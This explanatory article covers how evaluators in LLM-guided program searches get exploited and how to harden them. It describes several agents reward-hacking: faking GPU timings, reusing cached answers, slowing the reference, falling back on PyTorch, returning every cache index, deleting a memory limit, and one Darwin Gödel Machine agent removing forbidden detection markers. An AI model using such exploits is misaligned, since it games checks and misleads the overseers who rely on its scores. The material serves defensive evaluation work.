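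Every evaluator also has to decide how much numerical error to allow. If the tolerance is loose, a candidate can gain speed by calculating in a less precise format. If it is tight, the evaluator may reject a correct kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order. Gao and colleagues compute the reference in 64-bit arithmetic and measure the relative error of each output:

e = |ŷ − y| / (|y| + 10⁻⁷).

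For 32-bit numbers, the mean of e must be below 2⁻¹³ (about 0.00012), and no single e may reach ten times that. Relative error is misleading close to zero, where a harmless rounding difference can be large compared with the answer. If the kernel fails only there, the evaluator counts the errors and passes the kernel if there are no more than twice as many as an ordinary processor makes at the same precision. These rules make the checker more complicated, so it may have bugs of its own.

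### Time the right work

A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. The main program puts a kernel into a stream and carries on without waiting for it to finish. To time the kernel, the evaluator places a marker before and after it in the stream and measures the time between them. This works only if all the computation happens between the markers and happens again on each run.

Lin and colleagues saw both conditions fail when they had language-model agents optimise kernels for SOL-ExecBench. They sort the exploits into three types: running work outside the timed interval (concurrency), reusing earlier results (cached state), and changing the timer or the precision (altered environment). The table also includes the ordinary hardware cache, which can distort times without any exploit.

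| Flaw | Symptom | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrency: work runs in another thread or stream | The time jumps when the timer waits for the whole GPU | Count threads, forbid extra streams, wait for all work to finish | Honest kernels cannot use several streams either |
| Cached state: the candidate stores its first answer | The first run is slow and later ones almost instant | Fresh inputs at new memory addresses, repeated checks on new random values | More memory and copying |
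| Cached state: the output is an object that computes only when compared | The time hardly changes with the size of the task | Accept only ordinary, fully computed arrays | Excludes some legitimate array types |
| Hardware cache: data from the last run are still in fast memory | The time rises when other data pass through the GPU in between | Overwrite 256 MB of GPU memory before each timed run | The result describes a cold start |
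| Altered environment: the candidate replaces the timing functions | The reported time disagrees with an outside clock | Check the functions before and after, and run each candidate in its own process | Start-up time for every candidate |
| Altered environment: the candidate calculates in a less precise format | Small errors throughout the output | Tighter tolerances | May reject harmless rounding differences |

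Each 256 MB flush should take roughly 0.03 milliseconds, because the B200 GPU that SOL-ExecBench uses can move 8 trillion bytes per second, and the flush happens outside the timed interval. But a time measured after a flush can be too pessimistic. In a running model, a kernel often receives data that the previous kernel has just written, and some of it may still be in the cache. The flush also doesn't stop a candidate from reusing an old answer that it kept in the GPU's main memory. The evaluator needs the fresh inputs and new addresses to prevent that.

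One of the concurrency cases could easily be an unintentional bug. CUDA can record a sequence of kernels and replay it later with less overhead. An agent's program started a recording but launched its kernel on a different stream, so the recording was empty. The first pass ran the kernel properly and filled the output with the right answer. The timed replays did nothing, which left that answer in place. An evaluator can guard against this kind of error by clearing the output array before a timed run and checking what that same run produces.

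A speedup is a ratio, so a candidate can also raise it by slowing down the reference. Zhong and colleagues report a program that made the reference do extra work before each timed call, which produced a measured speedup of 93,862 times. They also report a less conspicuous variant that changes a global precision setting so that the reference runs in a slower mode. Running the two programs in separate processes prevents both exploits, as does timing the reference once, in advance, on a clean machine.

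Some of these repairs handicap legitimate kernels. SOL-ExecBench forbids extra streams, which PyTorch's compiler may use, so a candidate may be unable to match everything the baseline does. Lin and colleagues accept this because the large kernels in language models rarely gain much from several streams. Their reliance on PyTorch's memory management can also disadvantage kernels written without PyTorch on problems that fill more than half of the GPU's memory.

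Stricter testing also takes time. In each generation of the search by Lange and colleagues, writing and screening eight kernels took about three minutes, and compiling, checking and timing the best four took about six minutes.

Lin and colleagues' system flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for reward hacking. The true rate of exploitation may differ. The flags come partly from a judge model, a language model that reads the code, which can flag legitimate submissions and miss exploits. The count also omits exploits that nobody recognised. But if the rate is even roughly right, a search that evaluates 1,000 kernels will produce more than 100 exploits, and a program search keeps the ones its evaluator misses.

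### Confirm that the submitted kernel did the work

A program can give the right answer and be timed correctly, yet contain no useful kernel because it leaves the work to PyTorch. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in training a language model to write kernels by reinforcement learning. Early versions of the model copied the PyTorch reference into their answers, or wrapped it in code that fell back on it after an error. A stronger model did this less blatantly. On tasks that combined several operations, it wrote kernels for the easy ones, such as ReLU, and left the computationally heavy convolution in PyTorch.

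Their training method explains why such answers spread. In the simplest version, the model writes 16 kernels for a task, and the training program scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If 15 kernels fail and one passes by calling PyTorch, that one scores nearly four, however small its reward, and training pushes the model strongly towards it. A program search has a similar weakness early on, when the archive holds few working candidates and a wrapped copy of the reference may be the best of them.

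Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable starting model and gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's built-in operations. This rule is easy to enforce because the evaluator only has to search the answer's text, but it also forbids the sensible solution of writing one new kernel and using a well-tuned library for the rest. Someone who mainly wants a faster program may prefer to allow library calls, but should then credit the search only for the part it wrote.

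Gao and colleagues record which kernels the processor executes, because a text search cannot show which code ran. They give no credit for speed unless they can trace the run to the candidate's own kernel. By default, compiling counts for 20% of an operation's score, correct answers for 30% and speed for 50%. A program that only called existing kernels could therefore earn at most half the marks, even if it evaded the separate rule against doing so. Candidates that include precompiled machine code go to a human reviewer. Lin and colleagues had seen agents hide such code inside ordinary text, where nobody reading the source could tell what it did.

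CANN Bench also keeps 80 hidden cases for each operation on the organisers' server. They follow the same rules as the 20 public cases, but a kernel can't pass them by copying answers from the public set. The leaderboard was still in preparation when Gao and colleagues described it, and they report no outside submissions, so it is unclear how well these defences work in practice.

Even a genuine gain may disappear when the kernel runs on other inputs or another machine. Lange and colleagues tuned each robust-kbench kernel for speed at one input size and then timed it at others. The kernels for layer normalisation and for a linear layer with ReLU lost performance at the other sizes, while a kernel for a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network, kept its advantage. The ResNet kernel was 2.49 times faster than ordinary PyTorch on the H100 but only 1.34 and 1.40 times faster on two other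 NVIDIA GPUs. One backward kernel was 1.14 times faster than PyTorch on the H100 but slower than PyTorch on the other two.

Lange and colleagues report a best forward speedup of 2.5 times, although their table has several higher figures. On the H100, 8 of the 12 kernels beat the faster of PyTorch's two modes, one ties and three are slower. The geometric mean speedup is about 1.45 for the eight forward kernels and 1.11 for the four backward ones. These averages are rough because there are so few tasks, but they suggest that program search can still find moderate gains under a stricter evaluator.

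The benefit to a whole program is smaller again. If a kernel accounts for a fraction p of the running time and becomes s times faster, the program becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. A kernel that takes 20% of the time and runs 2.5 times faster speeds up the whole by about 1.14. Even this assumes that the rest of the program is unaffected, which may not hold if the new kernel needs its data in a different layout. SOL-ExecBench takes its problems from real models but times each piece separately. To claim a faster model, a developer has to put the kernel back into the model and time the whole.

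### Attack the evaluator before the search does

All these repairs target exploits that someone had already seen. Zhong and colleagues tried to find new ones in advance with three language-model agents. A *hacker* tries to get a high score without doing the task. If it succeeds, a *fixer* changes the evaluator to block the exploit. A *solver* then attempts the task honestly, and the change is kept only if the solver passes. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds of attack and repair.

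Two additions make the hacker and fixer more effective. The hacker can read the evaluator's code, which a normal candidate cannot. Because the KernelBench tasks share one evaluator, a fixer working on one task can also pass its repair to all the others. In the final version for the square matrix product, every repair came from work on a different task. They included separate processes for the reference and the candidate, unpredictable random seeds, and protected copies of the timing functions.

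To test the result, Zhong and colleagues gave a stronger model descriptions of the 15 publicly reported exploits and collected 133 attacks on the matrix task. Of these, 62% succeeded against the original evaluator, and none succeeded from the eighth round onwards. The same model also produced 49 attacks without hints, of which 76% succeeded against the original evaluator and none against the final one. The success rate of Claude Opus 4.7, from a different company, fell from 61% to zero without hints.

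On KernelBench, the hardened evaluator stopped every attack but at first also rejected every honest kernel. To save money, Zhong and colleagues had used the reference program as the solver. That program never loads custom CUDA code in the standard way, so the fixer could block that method without anyone noticing. They then showed the fixer one of the rejected kernels and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. After that change, 98% of one model's honest attempts and 92% of the other's passed, about as many as before the hardening, and the attacks still failed.

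The same relaxation failed on the evaluator from the fifth round, where it raised the success rate of unhinted attacks from zero to 61%. Anyone who loosens a check to accept more honest kernels therefore has to repeat the attacks. The honest kernels should also come from several authors or models, because different programmers use different parts of CUDA. One version of the evaluator accepted 94% of the honest kernels from one model but only 22% of those from the other.

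The results on Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks such as installing software through a computer's command line, were more modest. Across 77 tasks, the success rate of unhinted attacks fell from 39% to 17%, while the success rate of attacks based on exploits that people had discovered fell only from 50% to 39%. The solver here was a language model, which catches overly strict repairs earlier, but honest success still fell from 76% to 65%. On one task, the fixer compared the candidate's intermediate results with a reference, which also rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different method. Some tasks could not be repaired. One asked the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the test environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

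An evaluator that blocks every known exploit may still be vulnerable to unknown ones. In the KernelBench experiment, the known attacks stopped working by the eighth round, but the loop's own hacker was still finding new exploits when the experiment ended. In a version without access to the evaluator's code or shared repairs, the loop classified the evaluator as robust after two rounds because the hacker was too weak to break it, even though 52% of the known attacks still worked.

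The 133 attacks are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they are variations on 15 strategies. If 133 attacks drawn independently from everything a candidate might try had all failed, the true success rate would be below about 2% with 95% confidence. With only 15 independent attacks, it could be as high as 18%. Four of the 15 strategies depend on flaws in particular tasks, such as a loss with a predictable answer, and a test on matrix multiplication provides little evidence of whether those still work.

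Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it reached a reported speedup of 12 times, partly to exclude arguably legitimate uses of a less precise format. A false gain of 30% would not count, but it could easily win a round of program search. Their attackers also had no scores to learn from, whereas a program search receives a score for every candidate and builds on the best. If each candidate had a 0.1% chance of containing a working exploit, independently of the others, a search of 1,000 candidates would have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

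Attacking the evaluator is still worth doing, because an exploit is much easier to fix before a search than after it has filled the archive. Zhong and colleagues estimate that all their runs and tests cost about $5,000 in model fees, and the main KernelBench experiments took about 48 hours on eight GPUs. Someone with a single evaluator to protect could do a smaller version by giving a capable model the evaluator's code and asking it to cheat. They could then keep the successful attacks and a varied set of legitimate kernels as a permanent test, and run it after every change to the evaluator. An attack should count as successful if its gain is at least the smallest that the search would reward.

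## Defining a valid answer in algorithm, systems and mathematics searches

The evaluator of a GPU kernel can compare each output with that of a reference program. Most other searches have no reference answer, because nobody knows the best schedule or the densest packing in advance. Their evaluators must check that an answer is valid before scoring it, so the designer has to specify what "valid" means. Exploits in these searches usually violate a requirement that the designer took for granted and the evaluator never checked. This is how the schedules that left out 297 of 300 transactions passed.

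### A policy that kept everything

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) so that it need not recompute them for each new token it writes. For a long prompt, this store, the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy saves memory by choosing which tokens' results to keep. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for better policies.

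Each candidate scores every token and returns the positions of the tokens to keep. The evaluator discards the rest and tests the language model on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that mostly involve finding information in a long text. A candidate that must discard 88% of a 4,096-token prompt can keep 491 tokens.

At that setting, two of the team's search runs returned policies that scored 95.6. The model scored 95.7 with its whole cache, and the published policies in the comparison scored about 70 at best. Losing only 0.1 points after discarding seven-eighths of the cache would be remarkable, so Poudel and colleagues checked which tokens the two policies kept and found that both kept all of them.

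The original code found the k highest-scoring tokens with `np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`. The `argpartition` call reorders all the indices so that those of the top k tokens come last, and `[-k:]` keeps only those k. The fault was an edit that dropped `[-k:]`, so the function returned all the indices, and the evaluator never checked how many there were.

Take a prompt of ten tokens, numbered 0 to 9, and a budget of two. A candidate might return any of these:

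| Indices returned | Exactly two? | All different? | All between 0 and 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | no | yes | yes |
| 7, 7 | yes | no | yes |
| 9, −1 | yes | yes | no |

Only the first answer is valid. The last one lists the same token twice, because Python reads −1 as the last position. Without a length check, the second answer would get the highest score because the model would see its whole prompt. The repaired evaluator makes all three checks.

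The exploit also hid how good the policies were. When a policy returns every index, its token scores don't affect the result, so the search can't separate good scoring rules from bad ones. After the team restored the missing characters, the two policies that had tied at 95.6 scored 68.2, which is about as good as the published policies, and 27.0, which is far worse.

Some policies keep tokens in blocks of 20 and cannot match the budget exactly. For these, Poudel and colleagues require the indices to be distinct and in range, with the same number for each prompt in a batch. They don't check the total, which is set by the code that picks the blocks. If a candidate can change that code, it could keep every block and still pass. It would be safer to cap the total at the budget, so that a budget of 491 tokens would allow 24 blocks (480 tokens) but not 25 (500 tokens).

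### A lock that existed only in a comment

In a later run of 1,500 rounds, the team tried to keep the search from editing the selection code. Comment markers in the starting program enclosed the scoring rule, which the model could rewrite, but not the selection function. At round 1,073, with 83% of the cache discarded, the best program scored 90.7, about half a point below the policy the team later published. By round 1,264, a new best program scored 95.6, the same as a full cache, after an edit had removed the same few characters from the selection function. This run had no length check either.

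Poudel and colleagues discarded the program from round 1,264 and reported the one from round 1,073. This seems right because the later program compressed nothing. But the earlier program is weak evidence of what such a search can achieve. The team picked it after the search had already replaced it with the exploit. It came from a single run, because two sister runs had stalled, and the team notes that the result may have been luck.

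The lock failed because OpenEvolve 0.5.1, the version the team used, did not enforce it. The software applied each find-and-replace edit wherever it found the matching text, inside or outside the markers. Poudel and colleagues say the standard prompt did not mention the markers, but another part of their paper describes a prompt that asks for changes to the marked region, so it is unclear how explicitly the model was told to leave the rest alone.

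They propose adding about ten lines of code to reject any edit whose passage first occurs outside the markers, and a sentence in the prompt to tell the model about this rule. The evaluator would also check for outputs of the wrong length and for policies that keep everything.

The code has to reject edits that break a rule, because a long search gives the model many chances to break it even when the prompt states it. If a model breaks the rule once in 500 edits, a run of 1,500 rounds will contain about three violations, and any violation that raises the score will become a parent for later edits. The prompt should still state the rule, because without it the model will keep proposing edits that the code rejects.

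A simpler way to enforce the lock is for the evaluator to paste only the marked block from each candidate into its own clean copy of the program. This protects the text outside the block but not its behavior, because Python code inside the block can replace a function outside it while the program runs. The evaluator therefore still has to count the indices.

### Advice from systems research

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, applied three open-source search frameworks to ten problems in computer systems, such as scheduling jobs and moving data between clouds. They consider the field well suited to program search because validity is easy to check, for example by testing whether a load balancer has scheduled every task. However, the exploits in their own experiments show that people still have to work out which tests are needed.

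| Task | What the designer assumed | What a candidate did | A check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread a model's experts (specialised sub-networks) over GPUs | Every expert stays in use | Gave 97% of the experts zero weight | Every expert has at least one copy |
| Assign models to GPUs | The memory limit applies | Deleted the limit, caught the resulting error and carried on | The evaluator adds up the memory itself |
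| Copy data to several cloud regions | All the data arrive | Left out part of the data, which cut the cost by 90% | Every part reaches every region |
| Improve a team of language-model agents | Every stage of the evaluation runs | Skipped a stage | The evaluator records each stage as it finishes |

Cheng and colleagues added the check in the first row. For the memory-limit and missing-data exploits, they recommend restricting what the model can edit. Both appeared when the model could rewrite the whole file, and the team observed that full rewrites made exploits more frequent and more subtle. They advise starting with small edits to marked regions. If the search needs more variety, it can move to full rewrites after someone has removed any code from the file that the search does not need to change.

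The advice is sensible, but they support it with only these two cases. They give no count of exploits under each kind of edit, so it is hard to say how much difference the restriction makes. They also argue that smaller edits would have protected the memory limit, because it could be placed outside the marked region. That case used OpenEvolve, and if their version handled markers as version 0.5.1 did, the limit would have been no safer there than the selection function was in the cache search. A lock would probably not have helped at all with the neglected experts, because the search was meant to let the candidate program determine how they were treated.

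Their second recommendation is to test on varied workloads. One task was to finish jobs by a deadline on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. When the evaluator used only one pattern of availability, the resulting policies did worse on unseen workloads, and a wider set of patterns reduced the problem. The amount of feedback also affected the results. Policies cut costs by 7.7% when the model received only the average result, 13.0% when it received the five worst cases, and 10.2% when it received a detailed breakdown of every case. Cheng and colleagues attribute the smaller saving from the full breakdown to overfitting, which is plausible, though the comparison covers only one task.

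They also recommend smooth scores, which change gradually as a program improves. An invalid program should get a low score instead of zero, so that later rounds can reuse its good parts. In one of their experiments, the search repaired a program that had exceeded the 600-second limit. The repaired version took 2.6 seconds and became the best program in that search run.

That program had failed openly. An invalid program that scores well is more dangerous, and a fixed penalty may not stop it. If the cache evaluator had subtracted 10 points for returning too many indices, the policy that kept everything would still have scored 85.6, ahead of the 84.6 that the team's published policy scored at the same setting. Every invalid program needs to score below every valid one. Poudel and colleagues go further and record such a program as invalid output, with no quality score.

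### Exploited verifiers in mathematics

Mathematical conditions are precise, but an evaluator often checks only an approximation of them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and described a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the setup instead of solving the problem. One cause was using cheap language models that gave unreliable answers. Another was testing a condition on infinitely many points, such as a function being positive everywhere, at only a limited number of them.

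The very first problem they tried went wrong in this way. It asks how large the following quantity can be for a function f:

min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)².

The numerator is the overlap between f and a copy of itself shifted by t, taken at the worst shift. Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible value lies between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. According to Georgiev and colleagues, the search always found a highly irregular function that exploited these estimates to get an impossibly high score. Any score above the proved limit of 0.411 must be an error, so the limit is useful in the same way as the hardware limit for kernels.

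A simpler function shows how such an exploit works. If an evaluator samples functions at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, cos(20πx) gives the same values as the constant 1. The evaluator therefore estimates its integral from 0 to 1 as 1, while the true value is 0. The function also passes a test for positive values, although it falls to −1 halfway between the sample points. A finer grid would catch this function, but other functions would pass on that grid in the same way, and the search is rewarded for finding them.

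Georgiev and colleagues say that they would now restrict the search to step functions with a fixed step width and bounded values. This works because an evaluator can calculate the integrals of a step function without sampling. If f takes the values a₁, a₂, … on intervals of width h, its integral is h(a₁ + a₂ + …). For a shift of m whole steps, the overlap is

h(a₁a₁₊ₘ + a₂a₂₊ₘ + …).

The overlap changes linearly between whole steps, so its minimum must fall on a whole step (if h divides 1 evenly). The evaluator therefore needs to test only finitely many shifts.

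The restriction excludes some functions, but it doesn't seem to prevent progress. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve used a step function with 50,000 steps to raise a lower bound to 0.961, from 0.889 before the project.

### A tolerance that lets circles overlap

Even an exact formula can give a wrong result when a computer rounds its numbers. Packing circles into a square of side 1 is a good example, because several program searches have used it as a test. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) keeps the conditions for a valid packing apart from the score. For circles with centres (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radii rᵢ, the conditions are:

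- Every radius is positive.
- Every circle lies inside the square: rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ, and the same for yᵢ.
- No two circles overlap: (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)².

The score is the sum of the radii. These conditions don't check the number of circles, so the evaluator also has to count them. Otherwise, a program that returned 27 circles when the task was to pack 26 could meet every condition and score higher.

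In a good packing many circles touch, and rounding can make touching circles appear to overlap slightly. Evaluators therefore often allow a tolerance ε and accept two circles if the distance between their centres is at least rᵢ + rⱼ − ε. They relax the wall conditions in the same way.

Four circles of radius 0.25 fit exactly into the unit square, one in each corner. Each touches two others and two sides of the square, and the radii add up to 1. With a large tolerance of 0.01, a candidate can keep the same centres and increase each radius to 0.255. Neighbouring circles then overlap by 0.01, and each circle extends 0.005 beyond the square. The evaluator still accepts the packing and scores it at 1.02, even though four circles of that size cannot fit into the square.

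For n circles, the tolerance can add at most nε to the score, or 0.04 in this example, because reducing every radius by ε removes any overlap that the evaluator could have accepted.

The same calculation helps to judge published results for 26 circles. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that OpenEvolve's evaluator allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and AlphaEvolve's allows none. That tolerance could raise the sum of the radii by up to 0.000026. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) used OpenEvolve's evaluator and reported a sum of about 2.635983, against AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. The difference of 0.00012 is more than four times what the tolerance could add. The ShinkaEvolve team also reduced every radius by 10⁻⁸, which made the packing pass the exact test and lowered the sum by only 0.00000026. The gain is real, but without such a correction, a claimed improvement of less than 0.000026 could be due entirely to the tolerance.

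When the team repeated the search with the exact evaluator, the search needed more attempts and reached a slightly lower sum, 2.635978. A tolerance can make searching easier, so it is reasonable to search with one, then correct the result and check it exactly. Published results should also state the tolerance. *ThetaEvolve* gives ShinkaEvolve's tolerance as 10⁻⁷, but the *ShinkaEvolve* paper says 10⁻⁶.

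### Exact arithmetic, intervals and formal proof

Circles are easy to check exactly. If the program saves their coordinates and radii as ordinary decimals, these are fractions, which a computer can add, multiply and compare without rounding. The overlap condition uses squared distances, so the check needs no square roots, which often can't be written as fractions.

Exact arithmetic is slower, but only the final claim needs it. *Optimal Extensions of Cross-Sections* (2026), a paper on packing spheres in 38 to 43 dimensions, uses rounded numbers to guide its searches and exact integers or fractions for every calculation that decides a claim. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues wrote two verifiers. The fast one used rounded numbers and could be exploited, while the slower one used fractions and was more reliable.

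AlphaEvolve's search for kissing numbers combined a smooth score with an exact final result. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. During the search, each overlapping pair added a penalty equal to the depth of the overlap, so the program could gradually improve an invalid arrangement. Once the total penalty fell below about 10⁻²⁰, the researchers could prove that a small adjustment would produce an exact arrangement. In 11 dimensions, this raised the best known lower bound from 592 to 593.

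Calculating with more digits can make rounding errors less likely to affect a result, but it doesn't prove the result correct. *An Improved Lower Bound for Packing 203 Equal Spheres* (2026) describes a separate program that rechecked a packing with 100-digit arithmetic. The program tested all 20,503 pairs of spheres and 1,218 conditions at the walls and found no violations. The paper describes this as a numerical check, not an interval-arithmetic proof.

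Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it. Unlike sampling, it can prove a condition for infinitely many points at once. *Density of Binary Disc Packings* (2020) explains how to prove that f(x) ≤ g(x) for every x in a range, by calculating a range for each side and checking that the top of f's range is no higher than the bottom of g's.

Suppose we want to prove that x² − x + 0.8 is positive everywhere between 0 and 1. Over this range, x² lies between 0 and 1 and −x lies between −1 and 0, so the sum lies between −0.2 and 1.8. These bounds are too loose to prove the sum is positive, because they treat x² and −x as if they could vary separately. If we split the range in half, the sum lies between 0.3 and 1.05 for x from 0 to 0.5, and between 0.05 and 1.3 for x from 0.5 to 1, so it is always positive. Splitting could never prove that cos(20πx) is positive,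 because it is negative in places. An evaluator that requires such a proof won't accept a function that is negative between grid points, though it may reject a valid function if it stops splitting too early.

Testing individual cases cannot prove a claim that covers infinitely many of them. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that construct a Kakeya set, a set of points containing a line in every direction, on a grid whose side is a prime number. The aim was to make the set as small as possible. Because each construction was meant to work for infinitely many primes, the team asked Deep Think, another Google DeepMind system, for a proof and a formula for the size of the set, then compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. In one three-dimensional case, another system, AlphaProof, rewrote the proof so that it could be checked by Lean, a program that mechanically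 verifies every step.

This worked only because the proof was fairly elementary. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand. Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given, so it can accept a valid proof of a statement that omits one of the problem's requirements.

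### Writing the conditions before the score

It helps to write down the conditions for a valid answer before designing the score. A designer who begins with the score tends to think about what makes one answer better than another and can easily overlook what makes an answer valid. Suppose the task is to copy ten files to three cloud regions as cheaply as possible.

1. Write down what a user would need from the answer, without mentioning cost. Here, each of the three regions must receive all ten files intact.
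2. Turn each requirement into a test that the evaluator carries out on the result. It should count the 30 deliveries itself and not rely on a total that the candidate reports. Phrase each test as something that must be true. A program that rejects circles when their distance is *less* than the sum of their radii will accept a distance of NaN, because every such comparison with NaN is false.
3. Try some bad answers, such as an empty plan, one that sends the same file ten times, and one that omits a single delivery. The evaluator should reject them all. It should also accept several valid plans that work in different ways.
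4. Find a limit that no valid answer can beat. For the copying task, this could be the volume of data that must arrive multiplied by the lowest price any provider charges. Stop and inspect any plan that costs less.
5. Choose the tolerance, if the task needs one, and calculate how much it could add to a score. Recheck any smaller gain exactly before reporting it.
6. Decide how to score invalid answers. One option is to subtract a point for every missing delivery, so that a plan with 29 deliveries gets −1 and an empty plan gets −30, while every valid plan scores above zero. The search can then improve an invalid plan step by step, but no saving in cost can lift it above a valid one.
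7. Write the formula for valid answers last. Rank a few valid plans by hand and check that the formula puts them in the same order.

If the search still finds an exploit, the missing requirement should be added to the list from step 1 and the exploit to the bad answers in step 3. All of those answers should then be rerun, as they should after any change to an evaluator.

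## Keeping a self-modifying agent away from its own scoring

In the searches described so far, a language model edited a kernel, a policy or a mathematical construction, and a separate evaluator scored the result. Some systems instead search for better coding agents, which are programs that use a language model for programming tasks. A coding agent can edit its own source code, so the files it edits may include code that its score depends on. This happened in an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent removed the markers that the evaluator used to detect a fault.

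### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks. Each agent is a Python program built around a fixed language model, and the first one had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. A round of the search has five steps:

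1. The search picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's log from a benchmark task, usually a failed one, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The evaluator tries the child on 10 tasks and gives promising children more, up to 200 on one benchmark.
5. The child enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

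If an agent solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has n working children, its weight in the choice of parents is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children has a weight of 0.1. One that solves 20% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of about 0.05, so weak agents still get some chances. An exploit that raised the second agent's score to 90% would multiply its weight by about 21.

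After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, against 20.0% for the first agent. SWE-bench Verified is a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, which asks an agent to fix real issues in open-source Python projects. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, so the gain was about a third smaller on the full benchmark.

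OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and found that models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that at least 59.4% of 138 often-failed problems had tests that reject correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Both SWE-bench percentages are therefore poor measures of absolute skill, though the flaws matter less when comparing two agents that use the same model.

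### Markers for invented tool use

Zhang and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in their SWE-bench agents, sometimes hallucinated tool use when its input was very long, writing a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case, it wrote that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, but no test had run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that the false log stays in the agent's context, so later steps proceed as if the code had passed.

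The team then ran a separate 150-round search to see whether the agents could correct this fault. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it called a tool. The evaluator searched the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model had copied the log's format instead of calling a tool.

Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks, and each task was worth up to 2 points. The first point was for a log without invented tool use. The second was for using tools in every call to Claude, and an agent could earn it only after the first. If each point is all or nothing, the score is

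S = (1/3) Σ hᵢ(1 + uᵢ),

where hᵢ is 1 if the evaluator found no invented tool use on task i, and uᵢ is 1 if every call used a tool. Solving the task earned nothing.

The second-best agent, node 96 in the archive, scored 1.67. On the all-or-nothing reading, it got full marks on two tasks and 1 point on the third. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool result when the tool had not run. Zhang and colleagues count this as progress without hacking. Deleting such results keeps them out of later steps, but the model may still generate them.

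Node 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. The second removed the markers, which the agent had been instructed not to change. The new code recorded each tool's name, input and result under ordinary labels, and a comment described this as a structured format. With no markers in the log for the model to copy, the evaluator found none in the model's text and awarded full marks, but the underlying fault remained.

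The edit alone doesn't show whether the system removed the markers "deliberately", as The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote. The system may have been trying to defeat the check, or it may have been tidying up and ignored an instruction. Models do ignore instructions; some agents in the experiments in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) broke rules they had just quoted.

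The evaluator's mistake was to treat missing evidence as a clean result. An invented example shows one repair, in which the evaluator keeps its own count of real tool calls:

| Agent | Real tool calls | Marked calls in the log | Markers in the model's text | Original check | Check with a separate count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses tools properly | 12 | 12 | 0 | pass | pass |
| Invents one call | 11 | 11 | 1 | fail | fail |
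| Invents one call, markers removed | 11 | 0 | 0 | pass | invalid |

Even the repaired check would miss an agent that wrote the markers to the log but kept them out of the text the model reads. Comparing every tool result the model mentions with a record the agent cannot edit would be safer.

Three tasks are also a small sample. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent that fabricates tool use on one task will probably do so on others. If fabrication were instead independent across tasks and occurred on one in five, an agent would pass all three about half the time.

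### The benchmark gains came from other runs

The system removed its markers in the hallucination experiment, which had its own scoring function, not in the benchmark runs where scores rose from 20% to 50%. The benchmark runs scored agents by running each project's tests on the code they wrote, so deleting markers would not have raised their scores. People sometimes combine the two results. An online lesson, *Darwin Godel Machine*, reports the rise and adds that the system learned "along the way" to remove its markers to raise scores. Sakana AI may have added to the confusion by describing the invented test logs as reward hacking. The invented logs were a fault in the agent's work, and the exploit came later, when the team began to score agents on avoiding that fault.

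Other evidence suggests that the SWE-bench gain was real. When the team replaced the model inside the agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. It beat the first agent by only 1.3 points with one Claude model in place of o3-mini, and by 1.2 points with another.

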